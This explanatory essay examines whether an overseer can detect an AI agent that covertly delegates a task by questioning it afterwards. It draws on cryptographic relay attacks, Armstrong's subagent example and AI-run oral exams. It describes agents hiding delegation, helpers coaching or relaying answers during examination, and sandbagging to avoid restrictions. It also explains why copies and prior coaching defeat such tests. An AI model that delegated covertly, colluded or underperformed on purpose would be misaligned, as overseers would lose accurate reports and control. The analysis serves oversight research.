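# Which kinds of covert delegation by AI agents can be caught by questioning the agent about its solution

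## Covert delegation and the idea of testing for understanding

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that works through a task in many steps, searching the web, running code, editing files and deciding what to do next. It can often use other AI systems too. Covert delegation happens when an agent that was told to do a task itself gets some or all of the solution from elsewhere and does not say so. The source of that solution, called the helper here, may be another model, a second copy of the same model, a person or a published answer.

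One proposed check is an understanding test, in which the overseer asks the agent follow-up questions about its solution and judges from the answers whether the agent understands it. Teachers do much the same with a suspiciously good essay. The main alternative is architectural prevention, which means limiting what the agent can access so that it can't delegate, or logging what it accesses so that delegation leaves a record.

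The definition requires both that the agent was told to work alone and that it doesn't disclose the delegation afterwards, because delegation itself is ordinary practice. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, documents subagents as a standard feature of its coding tool and recommends them for several purposes, including sending work to cheaper models. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) treats an agent's choice between doing a task and delegating it as a matter of expected cost and confidence.

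Anthropic's *The advisor strategy* (2026) describes what is probably the closest open counterpart of covert delegation. A weaker model runs the task from start to finish and consults a stronger one when it meets a decision it cannot settle. The stronger model reads the shared context and sends back a plan or a correction. In Anthropic's coding tool, the user picks the advisor, the transcript shows the advisor's name during each call, and the user can open the advice whenever it comes back in readable form. The same exchange of text would be covert delegation if it happened without the user's permission and left none of these traces.

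The advice is also short, typically 400 to 700 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), and the weaker model writes everything else. So a helper can supply the decisive idea but hardly any of the text. The phrase "in part" has to cover this case, which is awkward for an examiner because the agent did write almost every line.

### Why it matters who did the work

Covert delegation can matter even when the result is correct, partly because people use results to judge an agent's ability. On BrowseComp, a web research benchmark, Anthropic's small model Haiku scored 19.7% alone and 41.2% with a stronger model as advisor. Someone who saw only the higher score and thought Haiku had worked alone would overestimate its score by a factor of two, and might not discover the mistake until the agent had to work without the advisor.

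Responsibility is another reason. Tomašev and colleagues argue that delegation divides a task and also assigns authority and responsibility, which settles who is accountable for the outcome. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026), a proposal for giving agents verifiable identities, uses one record to bind an agent to the human who answers for it and another to give the agent a permission that expires. In its example, a user called Alice lets an agent trade up to $50,000 between two set times. If that agent secretly passed its trading decisions to an outside model, Alice would still be accountable, but no record would name the system that made the decisions, and nobody would have given that system permission to trade.

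Some rules apply to only one agent, so a second agent can get around them. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, described an early form of this problem in 2020, in *Appendix: how a subagent could get powerful*. He criticised a family of proposals that try to keep an AI from becoming too powerful by penalising changes in its ability to achieve various other goals. In his example, a robot earns a reward for pressing a blue button at the far end of a long corridor. Any robot that enters an alcove along the corridor permanently gains the ability to teleport, and the first robot is penalised for going near one. Alone, it zigzags down the corridor, always staying two moves from the nearest alcove. If it has spare parts, it does better by building a second robot and then standing still. The second robot walks into an alcove, teleports to the blue button and earns the reward. The penalty stays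 at zero throughout, because the formula measures only what the first robot could achieve.

The natural fix is to extend the penalty to the second robot. Armstrong's longer treatment, *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*, explains that this is hard because designers would have to define in advance what counts as a subagent. A boulder rolling towards the button would also press it, but it makes no sense to ask what the boulder could have achieved had it decided to go elsewhere. To evade a penalty on gaining power, the first robot must give up some control over the second, because if the second robot obeyed every order, its abilities would count as the first robot's own.

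Armstrong's example is set in a toy world, and his robot has to build its helper, whereas a present-day agent may be able to reach one with a network call. In both cases, limiting one agent's power, tools or computing budget does not by itself limit the other agents it can use. Overseers try to close this gap when they also require the agent to do the task itself, but an agent that delegates covertly can still use a helper without those limits.

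### Provenance and present understanding

If an agent answers every question about its solution well, the overseer might conclude that the agent produced the solution, or only that the agent understands it now. Who or what produced a solution is called its provenance. An agent can fully understand a solution that it had no part in producing.

In May 2026, an internal model at OpenAI disproved the unit distance conjecture, which Paul Erdős raised in 1946. Erdős believed that among n points in the plane, the number of pairs exactly one unit apart grows barely faster than n. The model constructed sets of points where the number grows at least as fast as n^(1+δ), for a fixed δ greater than zero. Alon, Bloom and seven colleagues (2026) then digested the proof and presented a somewhat simplified and generalised version in *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*. After reading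 the model's proof, Will Sawin, one of the nine, saw that the construction could use a single ordinary prime number instead of many. He later raised δ from about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, the figure in the joint paper, to 0.014.

By any reasonable test Sawin understands this proof, in some respects better than the text he learnt it from. He did not find it. Everyone involved said so openly, so there was nothing covert about it, but an examiner who heard only Sawin's explanations would have had little to go on in guessing that history. (Being on the list of authors settles nothing either. Timothy Gowers, another of the nine, writes in the same paper that he lacks the background in algebraic number theory to assess the disproof in detail.)

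People can also struggle to explain work they did themselves. In *Students Struggle to Explain Their Own Program Code*, Lehtinen, Lukkarinen and Haaranen (2021) found that a third of the students in an introductory programming course had trouble explaining programs they had submitted. Assuming the students wrote those programs, an overseer who treated a poor explanation as proof of borrowing would have wrongly accused many of them. A solver, an agent that produced its own solution, can fail in the same way. Wrongly concluding that a solver borrowed its work is called a false alarm.

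The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) describes a dispute among philosophers over whether it matters how someone came to understand something. Jonathan Kvanvig thinks it matters rather little. He holds that a reader whose dyslexia happens to turn every error in an error-filled history book into a truth can come to understand the history. Duncan Pritchard objects that the grasp has to come from a reliable source or method. Neither view requires the person who understands something to have discovered it. An agent that covertly delegated a task to a strong model could therefore understand the resulting program on both views if it learnt from the model's correct explanation, since such a model looks like a reliable source.

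The more relevant disagreement is about whether understanding can pass from one mind to another by telling. Myles Burnyeat held that it does not pass in the way knowledge does. If I tell you when the train leaves, you then know it, but a teacher can explain how diabetes works and the class may still not understand it. Others, including Stephen Grimm, answer that understanding does pass when the listener already has the right concepts. An agent that could nearly have written the program itself presumably has most of them. If that is right, an agent can come to understand work it borrowed, and a test of understanding would measure real understanding without showing who did the work.

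Leyton-Brown and Shoham (2024), in *Understanding Understanding*, define understanding by a system's answers alone, regardless of how it came to give them. They treat a subject as a set of questions with a probability attached to each. A system understands the subject if its average score clears a pass mark (they suggest 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1) and it almost never (say, less than once in a thousand questions) gives a ridiculous answer, meaning one that scores zero. An overseer who adopts this definition can learn a good deal about what the agent understands now. To conclude that the agent did the work itself, the overseer must also assume that only an agent that did the work could answer so well. Whether that assumption holds depends on how the agent cheated.

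### One task, five agents

Take a hospital that needs a program to assign nurses to shifts for the coming month. Every shift needs a minimum number of nurses, and nobody may work a morning straight after a night. An overseer tells an agent to write the program alone, in a setting where a stronger model is within reach over the network. The program that comes back deals first with the shifts that the fewest nurses can cover. When it gets stuck, it undoes its latest assignment and tries another. It works, and any of these agents could have handed it in:

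- The solver wrote the program itself. Perhaps it began by filling the shifts in calendar order, saw the search run for hours, and changed the order.
- The unprepared borrower sent the task to the stronger model and handed in what came back without working through it. When the questions start, it has the code but no acquaintance with it.
- The studied borrower also took the program from the stronger model, but got an explanation along with it. It learnt that explanation before the questioning began.
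- The agent with a colluding helper has the stronger model's assistance for the examination as well as for the task. The helper coaches it beforehand on the questions that are likely to come up, or receives each question as it arrives and supplies the answer.
- The sandbagging agent deliberately answers below its real ability. It may have written every line and be able to defend each one, and still give vague or wrong answers, for instance because it expects tighter restrictions if it looks too capable.

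The categories can overlap. A studied borrower might also sandbag, and an agent might write most of the program itself and borrow only the idea of starting with the hardest shifts.

### What an examiner can ask

Programming teachers call this kind of examination *questions about learners' code*, meaning questions about the particular program a student wrote. *Automatically Generating Questions About Scratch Programs* (2025) notes that the main practical drawback is having to derive new questions for each submission. *Let's Ask AI About Their Programs* (2024) applied the method to language models, which wrote programs and then answered questions about them.

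The simplest way to question the agent is to ask it to explain a step, such as what the program does when no nurse is free for a shift. The program undoes its latest assignment and tries a different one. A competent reader who had never seen the program could work this out from the code right away.

Asking the agent to justify a choice against an alternative demands more of it. For example, it could be asked why the program fills the hardest shifts first instead of going by date. Reading the code is enough to see that the program does this, but the reason isn't in the code. A shift that only two nurses can cover is likely to cause a dead end sooner or later, and the program has less work to undo if it reaches that dead end early, before it has built half a month of assignments on top of the mistake.

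An examiner can also ask how a change would affect the program. For example, the examiner might ask whether the program would still find a schedule whenever one exists if somebody deleted the ordering rule. It would, because it would still eventually try every combination, though it might take far longer. An agent that has only picked up that the rule is "important" may well say that the program would fail.

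The examiner can also ask a transfer question, which changes the problem so that repeating an explanation is not enough to answer it. For example, the examiner might ask the agent to adapt the program for two hospitals that share their nurses and are an hour's travel apart. The idea is old in education. Leyton-Brown and Shoham quote Benjamin Bloom's 1956 requirement that students should not be able to solve the new problem just by remembering how they solved a similar one in class. It is difficult to judge how much to change the problem. If the variant is too similar to the original, the helper's explanation may already cover it, but if it is too different, even an agent that solved the original may fail.

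These four kinds of question correspond fairly well to the philosopher Alison Hills's account of what it takes to understand why something is so. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology*, she lists six abilities: to follow someone else's explanation, to explain in one's own words, to draw the conclusion from the reason, to give the reason when told the conclusion, and to do each of the last two for a different reason and conclusion. None of the six concerns where the explanation came from. The entry also mentions in passing that one can understand the quadratic formula without knowing who introduced it.

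The remaining question is how the agent found the solution, including what it tried first, what it discarded and where it got the idea of starting with the hardest shifts. Only this question is directly about provenance, and many different histories could have led to the same finished program. The unit distance proof is an example. The model built its argument on one type of infinite tower of number fields ("pro-3"), and Alon and colleagues found that another type ("pro-2") was slightly simpler to write down. They say the model's reason for its choice is unclear. The only clue they mention is a line about possible "nuisances" with the simpler type in the model's reasoning trace, the step-by-step reasoning it writes before its answer. They had rebuilt the whole proof and could compare the two options on their merits, but they had to go to the trace for the history of the choice. A borrower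 asked the same question about the nurses' schedule would need something like that trace from its helper, or would have to make the history up.

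## What questions and answers can prove in theory

How much an answer about the nurses' schedule should change the overseer's mind depends on how likely a solver and a borrower would each be to give it. If borrowers give excellent answers as often as solvers do, an excellent answer is no evidence about who wrote the program.

### Answers as evidence

Suppose 10% of the agents given this task borrow their program. A solver answers each question well with probability 0.90, an unprepared borrower with probability 0.30, and a borrower that has studied the program with probability 0.88. These numbers are invented, and the calculation treats the answers as independent.

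Before questioning, the odds of borrowing are 1 to 9, a probability of 10%. By Bayes' rule, each good answer multiplies those odds by the borrower's probability of a good answer divided by the solver's. If borrowers are unprepared, the factor is 0.30/0.90, or one third, so three good answers lower the odds to 1 to 243 and the probability of borrowing to about 0.4%. If borrowers are studied, the factor is 0.88/0.90, or about 0.98, so three good answers lower the probability only to about 9.4%.

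Asking more questions also helps rule out studied borrowers, but very slowly. If the agent is in fact a solver, reducing the overseer's estimate of the probability of borrowing from 10% to 1% takes about three questions on average when the possible borrowers are unprepared, and about 1,200 when they are studied. Real answers are also less independent than this calculation assumes. Three good answers that all draw on the same paragraph of a helper's explanation provide little more evidence than one.

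An overseer who has to act on the answers needs a rule for when to accuse. With three questions, the invented numbers give these results:

| The overseer accuses after | Solvers accused | Unprepared borrowers caught | Studied borrowers caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| any bad answer | 27.1% | 97.3% | 31.9% |
| two or more bad answers | 2.8% | 78.4% | 4.0% |
| three bad answers | 0.1% | 34.3% | 0.2% |

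Accusing an agent after two bad answers works fairly well against unprepared borrowers, but about a quarter of the accused would be solvers, because there are nine solvers for every borrower. If only 1% of agents borrowed, solvers would make up 78% of the accused. None of the rules is much use against studied borrowers, because a rule strict enough to catch more of them accuses almost as many solvers.

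There is a general limit behind the table. Let P be the probability distribution of a solver's answers over the whole interview, and Q the distribution of a borrower's. Any rule for accusing amounts to a set A of possible transcripts, the ones that lead to an accusation. The detection rate is Q(A) and the false alarm rate is P(A). The total variation distance between P and Q is the largest difference in probability that any set of transcripts can show:

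TV(P, Q) = max over A of |Q(A) − P(A)|

The detection rate therefore cannot exceed the false alarm rate by more than this distance. The limit applies to experienced human judges as well as statistical classifiers. Tossing a coin in doubtful cases doesn't get around it, because that only averages over several sets. In the example, the distance is 0.756 for unprepared borrowers, which the two-bad-answers rule reaches, and 0.0475 for studied borrowers, which the strictest rule reaches.

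Examiners can increase the distance between P and Q by asking better questions. A follow-up that depends on the previous answer may separate them where a fixed list of questions would not. But if P and Q are identical whatever the examiner asks, the distance is zero no matter how many questions the examiner asks.

### When the helper is a copy of the agent

P and Q can be identical in at least one case. A language model's next answer depends on its weights (the numbers set by training), the text it has been given and usually some randomness in the choice of words. Suppose an agent sends the scheduling task to a second copy of its own model, then loads the copy's full record of the work, including its reasoning trace, false starts and the output of every test run. A solver would start the questioning with the same weights and the same kind of record. P and Q are therefore the same distribution,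 and a test that flags 60% of these borrowers will also flag 60% of solvers.

Questions about the history of the solution don't help here either. If the examiner asks what the agent tried first, the borrower can look in the record, find the attempt in calendar order that ran for hours, and describe it as accurately as a solver could.

The argument holds only if the record is complete and the borrower's text omits the message in which it asked for help. If that message is still there, an examiner can look for signs of it, although an agent intent on hiding it can try to answer as if it were absent. If the message is gone, the agent has no trace of having delegated anything, so it would say that it did the work and would not be lying in any ordinary sense. Only evidence from outside the conversation, such as a log of the call, could then show whether it had delegated.

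Treating a copy's work as the agent's own seems about right for measuring ability, since the result shows what the model can do. It seems wrong for limits on computing time, since an agent allowed one hour could start ten copies and use up to ten extra hours.

In most cases the copying will be less complete. The helper may pass on only a short summary, or it may be a stronger model whose explanation the agent can follow but could not have produced. The distance then depends on what the borrower still lacks. A transfer question, such as the one about two hospitals that share their nurses, can expose a weaker agent because answering it takes some of the ability needed to write the original program. But a question that solvers and borrowers fail equally often doesn't help tell them apart, so the examiner has to find questions that solvers can answer and borrowers can't, which is harder than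 finding difficult ones.

### Proofs of knowledge

Cryptographers have a precise theory of what one party can establish by questioning another that it doesn't trust. A prover makes a claim, and a verifier sends it random challenges and checks the replies. *State of the Art Report* (Woodcock, Andersen and colleagues, 2022), a survey of methods for checking other machines' computations, compares one such protocol, sum-check, to a television detective who listens to a suspect's whole story and then asks about smaller and smaller details. The prover claims that a polynomial's values over an enormous set of inputs add up to a certain total. In each round the verifier fixes one more variable at a random value, and the prover has to send a simpler polynomial that agrees with its previous one. If the original total was false, the prover will almost certainly end up contradicting a value that the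 verifier can look up.

This works because the prover's claim is false. A borrower's program, however, may be correct, in which case everything the borrower says about it can also be true. Only the borrower's account of where the program came from is false, and the examiner usually has no independent value to check that account against at the end.

Sum-check establishes that a statement is true. A proof of knowledge also establishes that the prover knows something, such as a secret number. Cryptographers define "knows" precisely using a knowledge extractor, an algorithm that interacts with the prover and recovers the secret. In Woodcock and colleagues' definition, the extractor must succeed at least as often as the prover convinces the verifier. A prover that reliably passes the test must therefore hold the secret in a form that someone could, in principle, extract.

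The standard example is Claus Schnorr's protocol. It uses a number g whose powers repeat in a cycle of length q. The prover's secret is x, and everyone knows y = gˣ. In real use the numbers are so large that nobody can feasibly work back from y to x. For a toy version, take remainders after division by 23 and let g = 2, whose powers repeat every 11 steps. If the secret is x = 7, then y is 2⁷ = 128, which leaves 13. The protocol runs as follows:

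1. The prover picks a random number r, say 4, and sends t = gʳ = 16. This commits it to r without revealing r.
2. The verifier sends a random challenge c, say 3.
3. The prover replies with s = r + cx, taking the remainder after division by 11. Here that is 4 + 21 = 25, which leaves 3.
4. The verifier checks that gˢ equals t·yᶜ. Both sides come to 8.

If an extractor could return the prover to the moment after step 1, with the same r, and send the challenge 5 instead, it could work out the secret. The reply would be 4 + 35 = 39, which leaves 6 after division by 11. The two replies differ by 3 and the challenges by 2, so 2x must leave 3 after division by 11, and x is 7. In general, x = (s₁ − s₂)/(c₁ − c₂). An ordinary verifier can't do this, because an honest prover picks a fresh r each time and a single reply doesn't reveal x. The extractor shows that being able to answer two different challenges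 from the same starting point amounts to knowing x.

An overseer may be able to rewind a software agent in this way by restoring a saved state and asking a different question. This would help catch answers that the agent invents as it goes along, but it would still reveal only what the agent can say when questioned.

The order of the steps matters because an impostor who doesn't know x can cheat if it learns the challenge in advance. Suppose it learns that the challenge will be 3. It can choose the reply first, say s = 5, and work backwards to t = 18. The check then succeeds, with 9 on both sides, but the same preparation fails if the challenge turns out to be 5. Without knowing x, an impostor can prepare for only one of the eleven challenges, since preparing for two would be enough to compute x. An understanding test should likewise obtain the finished solution before revealing any questions,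 and draw those questions from a range too wide for a coach to cover. These precautions are less effective than in Schnorr's protocol, because one explanation of a program prepares the agent for many questions.

Schnorr's protocol guarantees that whoever is answering has the secret now. The extractor would recover the secret, 7, whether the prover chose the number itself or heard it from a friend. Passing the protocol therefore doesn't show that the prover found the secret itself, just as Will Sawin's command of the unit distance proof doesn't show that he discovered it.

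The guarantee also doesn't show that the answers come from one machine. Two machines can split the secret x = 7 and the number r = 4 between them, so that the first holds 3 and 1, and the second holds 4 and 3. When the challenge 3 arrives, the first machine computes 1 + 3 × 3 = 10, and the second computes 3 + 3 × 4 = 15, which is 4 modulo 11. Their results add up to 14, which is 3 modulo 11, the same reply a single prover would send. Neither machine knows x. The theorem still holds, because its "prover" is everything the verifier is talking to, and the two machines together have the secret.

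In one branch of the theory, the verifier questions several provers separately. Woodcock and colleagues compare this to police isolating suspects and questioning each one alone. The provers may agree on a strategy beforehand but cannot communicate once the questioning starts, and the verifier looks for inconsistencies between their answers. An overseer who suspected a particular helper could question it and the agent separately about how the schedule was made. This might expose a history that the agent had made up on the spot, but it would do much less against two systems that had shared a record and agreed that the agent should claim it. The overseer would also have to know which helper to question and be able to stop the two from communicating, which already involves a good part of the work of controlling the agent's surroundings.

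### Relays and willing accomplices

In 1976 the mathematician John Conway described a little girl who can't play chess but takes on two grandmasters by post. She plays white in one game and black in the other, and sends each grandmaster's moves to the other as her own. The grandmasters are really playing each other, so she either beats one of them or draws with both. Anyone who judged her by her moves would think she was a very strong player.

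In *Special Uses and Abuses of the Fiat-Shamir Passport Protocol*, Desmedt, Goutier and Bengio turned this into an attack on an identification scheme devised by Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir, in which a card proves that it contains a secret without revealing it. An impostor passes one round of the basic version with probability 1/2, so the verifier repeats the round until the chance of an impostor passing every round is negligible (about one in a million after 20 rounds). Shamir had told a journalist that he could visit a Mafia-owned store a million times and its owners still would not be able to impersonate him.

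The attack, which Desmedt and colleagues call mafia fraud, involves four people. An honest customer is about to pay in a restaurant whose owner belongs to a gang. The owner has a secret radio link to another gang member, who is buying a diamond at a jeweller's at the same time. The jeweller's device sends a challenge to the gang member's card, which relays it to the restaurant. The restaurant's device presents the challenge to the customer's card as its own, and the answer travels back the same way. The jeweller is then convinced that the customer is in the shop. The gang does this without breaking the cryptography or learning the customer's secret. Extra rounds of challenges would not help, because the customer's card answers every one correctly.

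*A Framework for Analyzing RFID Distance Bounding Protocols* (Avoine, Bingöl and colleagues, 2010) gives a more recent version with contactless bank cards. A thief's accomplice scans the lockers in a swimming pool's changing room until a card responds, and the thief then pays at a distant till by relaying the terminal's requests to that card. The thieves can pass the messages on without understanding them.

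Cryptographers call it terrorist fraud when the owner of a secret willingly helps someone else impersonate them. *Secure Implementation of Identification Systems* (Bengio, Brassard and colleagues, 1991) gives the example of a terrorist who presents himself at a border as somebody else. The real person, who is far away, receives the customs officer's challenges by radio and answers them. An agent is in much the same position as the terrorist if a colluding helper answers for it during questioning.

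An AI agent may find the mafia version easier to arrange, because the helper doesn't have to know that an examination is going on. A model that explains programs to anyone who asks will explain this one. Training models to refuse to collude would therefore not be enough to stop live help, since a helper deceived about the purpose hasn't agreed to collude. There is also some evidence on willing helpers. *Despite Instructions* (Dineen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) cites several earlier studies in which language-model agents colluded when rewarded for it.

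Bengio and colleagues considered having both sides prove their identities, but this does not work because the conspirators can relay those proofs too. They propose cutting the radio link instead. The traveller hands over the card, and the officer puts it in a box that becomes a Faraday cage, an enclosure that blocks radio waves, when the door is closed. The card and the equipment inside the box then exchange the questions and answers. They admit that radio may not be the only channel and mention ultrasound, so the officer needs a cage that blocks or detects every known means of communication.

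The equivalent for an AI agent is to cut off its network access, and any other route to a helper, while it answers. If the isolation is complete, the agent can't consult a helper, but it can still use whatever it was given beforehand. Desmedt and colleagues describe a simpler fraud of this kind, which they call renting passports. Alice tells Brigitte her secret before the journey, so Brigitte can answer every challenge alone, even inside a cage, and Alice has an alibi for any crime she commits at home. The paper concludes that the protocol identifies the secret instead of the person.

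Bengio and colleagues suggest that an authority issue the secret inside a tamper-proof card, so that its owner never learns it. That stops Alice from telling Brigitte the secret, but Alice can still lend her the card. Both papers conclude that only constant identity checks, as in a police state, would do much against lending. An explanation of a scheduling program is even harder to protect, because it isn't locked in a tamper-proof card and the helper can simply write it out.

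### Using response time

Distance-bounding protocols exploit the time a relay takes. The verifier sends a challenge and measures how long the reply takes. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 metres in a microsecond, so a reply that arrives within a microsecond of the challenge came from no more than about 150 metres away. Brands and Chaum designed the first such protocol in *Distance-Bounding Protocols* (1994). It has a slow preparatory phase, a fast phase in which the verifier times many short exchanges, and a slow final phase that completes the proof of identity.

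The reply must take almost no time to compute, because a relay can use any time allowed for computation. A later protocol by Gerhard Hancke and Markus Kuhn therefore does all the heavy computation before the timed rounds begin. The card and the reader exchange random numbers and use them, with a key they share, to compute two rows of bits. In each timed round, the reader sends a single random bit, and the card replies with the next bit from the first or second row, depending on which bit it received. By contrast, Avoine and colleagues mention a widely used standard for contactless cards that lets a card request up to 4.949 seconds to respond, which is long enough for a relay over thousands of kilometres.

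A language model may need several seconds to explain why a program fills the hardest shifts first, and the time varies with the question, the length of the answer and how busy the hardware is. A message takes only a fraction of a second to travel to a distant data centre and back, so the delay from a relay is lost in this ordinary variation. An examiner might notice a clumsy relay in which the agent waits for a second model to write a long answer before starting its own, but this would be statistical evidence, subject to false alarms, rather than a physical limit like the one set by the speed of light. Asking only questions with instant answers would tighten the timing, but such questions would test very little understanding.

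Timing can't detect help given before the clock starts. Even the Hancke and Kuhn protocol has this weakness in a small way. A distant owner who takes part in the slow phase can compute both rows of bits and send them to an accomplice beside the reader, who can then reply at full speed once the clock starts. The rows will be different next time, so the accomplice gains nothing permanent. A designer can discourage such help by letting anyone who has both rows work out the long-term key, so that the owner can't help even once without giving away the key.

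The standard definition of terrorist fraud allows for this limit. Avoine and colleagues define it as help that raises the accomplice's chance of success now without giving her any advantage in future attacks. If the owner hands over the key, the accomplice becomes another holder of the key, and a protocol that tests for the key will accept her. Protocol designers can leave that case out because key owners usually have good reason not to share their keys. A helper that explains a scheduling program has no such reason, because it loses nothing if the agent remembers the explanation and uses it again later.

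So isolation and timing work only against help that arrives during the questioning. If an overseer makes live help impossible, an agent with a colluding helper is equivalent in the test to a studied borrower, and how well it does depends partly on how many of the questions its helper foresaw. Suppose, with the invented numbers from before, that the helper foresees 80% of the questions and that coaching lets an otherwise unprepared agent answer those as well as a solver does. The agent then answers a question well with probability 0.78. After three good answers, the probability of borrowing is about 6.7%, far closer to the figure for studied borrowers than to the 0.4% for unprepared ones.

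### Cryptography against outsourcing

A few constructions address delegation itself, and most come from cryptocurrencies. Bitcoin miners compete to find a number that, when hashed together with some other data, gives a result below a target. A hash function turns any input into a short, random-looking output, so miners can only try one number after another. Many miners work in pools. A pool's operator puts its own public key into the data, so only the operator can receive the reward, and members prove that they are working by sending in numbers whose results come close to the target. In 2014 the largest pool briefly had more than half of all mining power, enough to threaten the currency's security.

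*Nonoutsourceable Scratch-Off Puzzles to Discourage Bitcoin Mining Coalitions* (Miller, Kosba and colleagues, 2015) proposes a puzzle that makes it dangerous for a miner to let others do the work. The miner first generates a large set of secret random strings and publishes a single hash that commits it to all of them. Each attempt at the puzzle uses a selection of the strings, so someone who makes many attempts needs most of them. After a success, the miner claims the reward by revealing a further selection, which depends on who is to be paid. A worker who has made most of the attempts for somebody else therefore has enough strings to claim the reward for itself.

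In this version, called weakly nonoutsourceable, a worker who takes the reward leaves evidence that the operator can use to pursue them. Operators can also require workers to put down a deposit, which a smart contract (a program that runs on the blockchain) confiscates as soon as they claim a reward themselves. The strong version adds a way to claim the reward without revealing which worker took it, so neither a legal contract nor a smart contract can punish the theft. However, *Strongly Nonoutsourceable Scratch-Off Puzzles in Blockchain* (2023) concludes that none of the earlier puzzles could provide strong protection in the real world.

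Even a perfect puzzle of this kind could only deter delegation, not detect it. It gives the helper a chance to steal the prize, which is a deterrent only if the prize is valuable, the helper wants it and the person delegating doesn't trust the helper. Anyone who trusts the helper can hand over all the strings and delegate freely. The author of a nurses' schedule wins no prize that a helper could take, and a second copy of the agent's own model may not care which copy gets the credit. The closest equivalent would probably be a reward for any helper that reported having supplied a solution, but that would work only on helpers that realised what was happening and wanted the reward.

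Stefan Dziembowski, Sebastian Faust and Tomasz Lizurej addressed the problem of the split secret in 2023 with what they call proofs of individual knowledge. Ordinary proofs of knowledge can't distinguish one machine with the secret from two machines with half each. *On the Pitfalls of Modeling Individual Knowledge* (Ciszewski, Dziembowski and colleagues, 2025) describes a proof of individual knowledge as meant to show that the prover physically stores the secret on a machine it controls. The prover has to compute a huge number of hashes that involve the secret before a deadline. Machines that each have part of the secret could compute the same hashes jointly without pooling their parts, but they would be much slower and miss the deadline. The proof assumes that this difference in speed is real and that the parties have some reason not to give each other the whole secret.

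Mahimna Kelkar and colleagues (2024) studied a related problem, which they called complete knowledge. People can restrict a cryptographic key by locking it inside secure hardware that signs only certain messages. A voter could sell a vote this way, by letting the buyer control the key for one election only. *Liquefaction* (Austgen, Fábrega and colleagues, 2024) describes a wallet platform built to show that the usual assumption of a single person or organisation controlling each key is fragile. A proof of complete knowledge is meant to show that the prover holds the key without such restrictions. Kelkar and colleagues gave two ways to produce one, the first using secure hardware that can attest to what it is running, and the second using the specialised chips of Bitcoin miners, which compute hashes so fast that a system restricting the key could not match them.

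Both the puzzles and the proofs also rely on assumptions about how hash functions behave, and some of these were wrong. Ciszewski and colleagues point out that several of the designs treat hashing a long message as one indivisible step. Real hash functions read a long message in blocks and carry a short internal state from each block to the next. One machine can process the part of the message it has and send that state, which is 32 bytes in Bitcoin's hash function, to another machine, which continues from there. The two machines can then be as fast as one, although neither has the whole message. Ciszewski and colleagues used this to build practical attacks on the schemes of Miller and Kelkar, and proposed modified versions that avoid the problem.

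The flaw looks fixable for hashing, because a designer can choose a calculation that can't be divided without a lot of communication. Nobody knows how to choose a programming task with that property, and some ordinary tasks clearly lack it. For example, the advice in Anthropic's advisor arrangement is short enough that it could reach the weaker model in the time it takes to run one test of its program.

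These schemes also need an exact string to test for. A verifier can check a hash of a secret key, but having a particular string doesn't amount to understanding why the program fills the hardest shifts first. An overseer could ask the agent for a proof of individual knowledge, showing that it stores the program's full text by itself. The proof would be sound, but any agent that borrowed the program could give it too, because it would also have the text.

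## Examining people about their own work

Universities have long questioned people about their own work, as when doctoral candidates defend their theses. Interest in such examinations has grown since students began using language models to write coursework, and models now conduct some of them. There is fairly good evidence on what these examinations reveal about a student's understanding, but much less on whether they reveal who did the work.

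### Two examinations conducted by AI

*Explain Your Code* (Sarne, Sagi and Ben Zion, 2026) describes an operating systems course at Bar-Ilan University in which a language model examined all 247 students on programs they had submitted. The students sat 546 examinations across three exercises. They had 16 minutes per examination to answer three questions in writing, with their code displayed beside the questions.

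The model tied each question to particular lines of the student's code and wrote it during the examination, so nobody could learn the wording in advance. It scored each answer from 1 to 5 and used the score to set the difficulty of the next question. A score of 5 required an explanation of both what the code did and why. One student's program contained a function that received signals from the operating system and did nothing with them, and the model asked why the function didn't print the result itself. The student gave sensible practical reasons but missed the main one, which is that the usual printing command isn't safe to use at that point, and scored 3.

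Two more instances of the model did the grading. One reviewed the code without seeing the examination, and the other graded the transcript without direct access to the code. On the third exercise, which Sarne and colleagues had chosen in advance for their main analysis, the correlation between oral score and code quality was −0.073, indistinguishable from zero with 216 students. The oral score's correlation with students' grade average in the rest of their degree was 0.419. The course's automatic tests hardly separated the students. On the second exercise, 99.4% of the students examined scored at least 90 out of 100 on those tests, while their oral scores ranged from 15 to 93.

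So the code gave little indication of how well a student could explain it, which is a good reason to question students. But the study doesn't test whether questioning detects borrowed code, because the course allowed AI assistants and Sarne and colleagues did not compare the results with any record of who wrote the code.

The examining model rated its confidence that the student had written the code, looking for details that only someone who had worked on it would know. The system combined these ratings with an assessment of coding style and recorded authorship as "not established" in 9 of 83 sittings on the first exercise, 7 of 162 on the second and 3 of 216 on the third. Nobody validated these judgements. Staff received them as advice, and grades did not depend on them.

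One case shows why validation would matter. The code reviewer found the same pattern repeated across four files with no traces of development, and took this as a strong sign of machine-written code. The student then explained the program well and scored 92, and the system recorded authorship as established. The examination would probably have gone much the same way whether the student wrote the program or a model wrote it and the student studied it carefully.

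The correlation with grade average supports using the score to test understanding, but it is a problem for detecting borrowed work. If the score partly reflects general academic ability, an examiner who treats low scores as signs of borrowing will tend to accuse weak students who did their own work and clear strong ones who didn't. A single examination is also unreliable evidence for an accusation. Regrading the same transcript gave almost the same score, but students' scores on two exercises had a correlation of only 0.313. Some of the difference between a student's two scores may be real, since a student can understand one program better than another. Sarne and colleagues point out that human examiners were about as consistent in another large course, where two five-minute examinations of the same students had a correlation of 0.34.

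*Scalable and Personalized Oral Assessments Using Voice AI* (Ipeirotis and Rizakos, 2026) describes spoken examinations at New York University. Ipeirotis and Rizakos tried them after noticing that many students could not explain a single decision in the polished analyses they had submitted. They examined 36 students in one semester, for an average of 22 minutes each, and 37 in the next, for an average of 30 minutes. One AI agent checked the student's identity, a second asked about the student's own project, and a third discussed a business case from the course.

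Three models from different companies then graded each transcript on five criteria. They first worked independently, then read one another's scores and reasons and revised their own. After the revision, the share of scores on which all three agreed rose from 29% to 74% in the first group of students and from 49% to 86% in the second. Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement beyond chance and is considered good above 0.8, rose from 0.52 to 0.86 in the first group and from 0.65 to 0.90 in the second.

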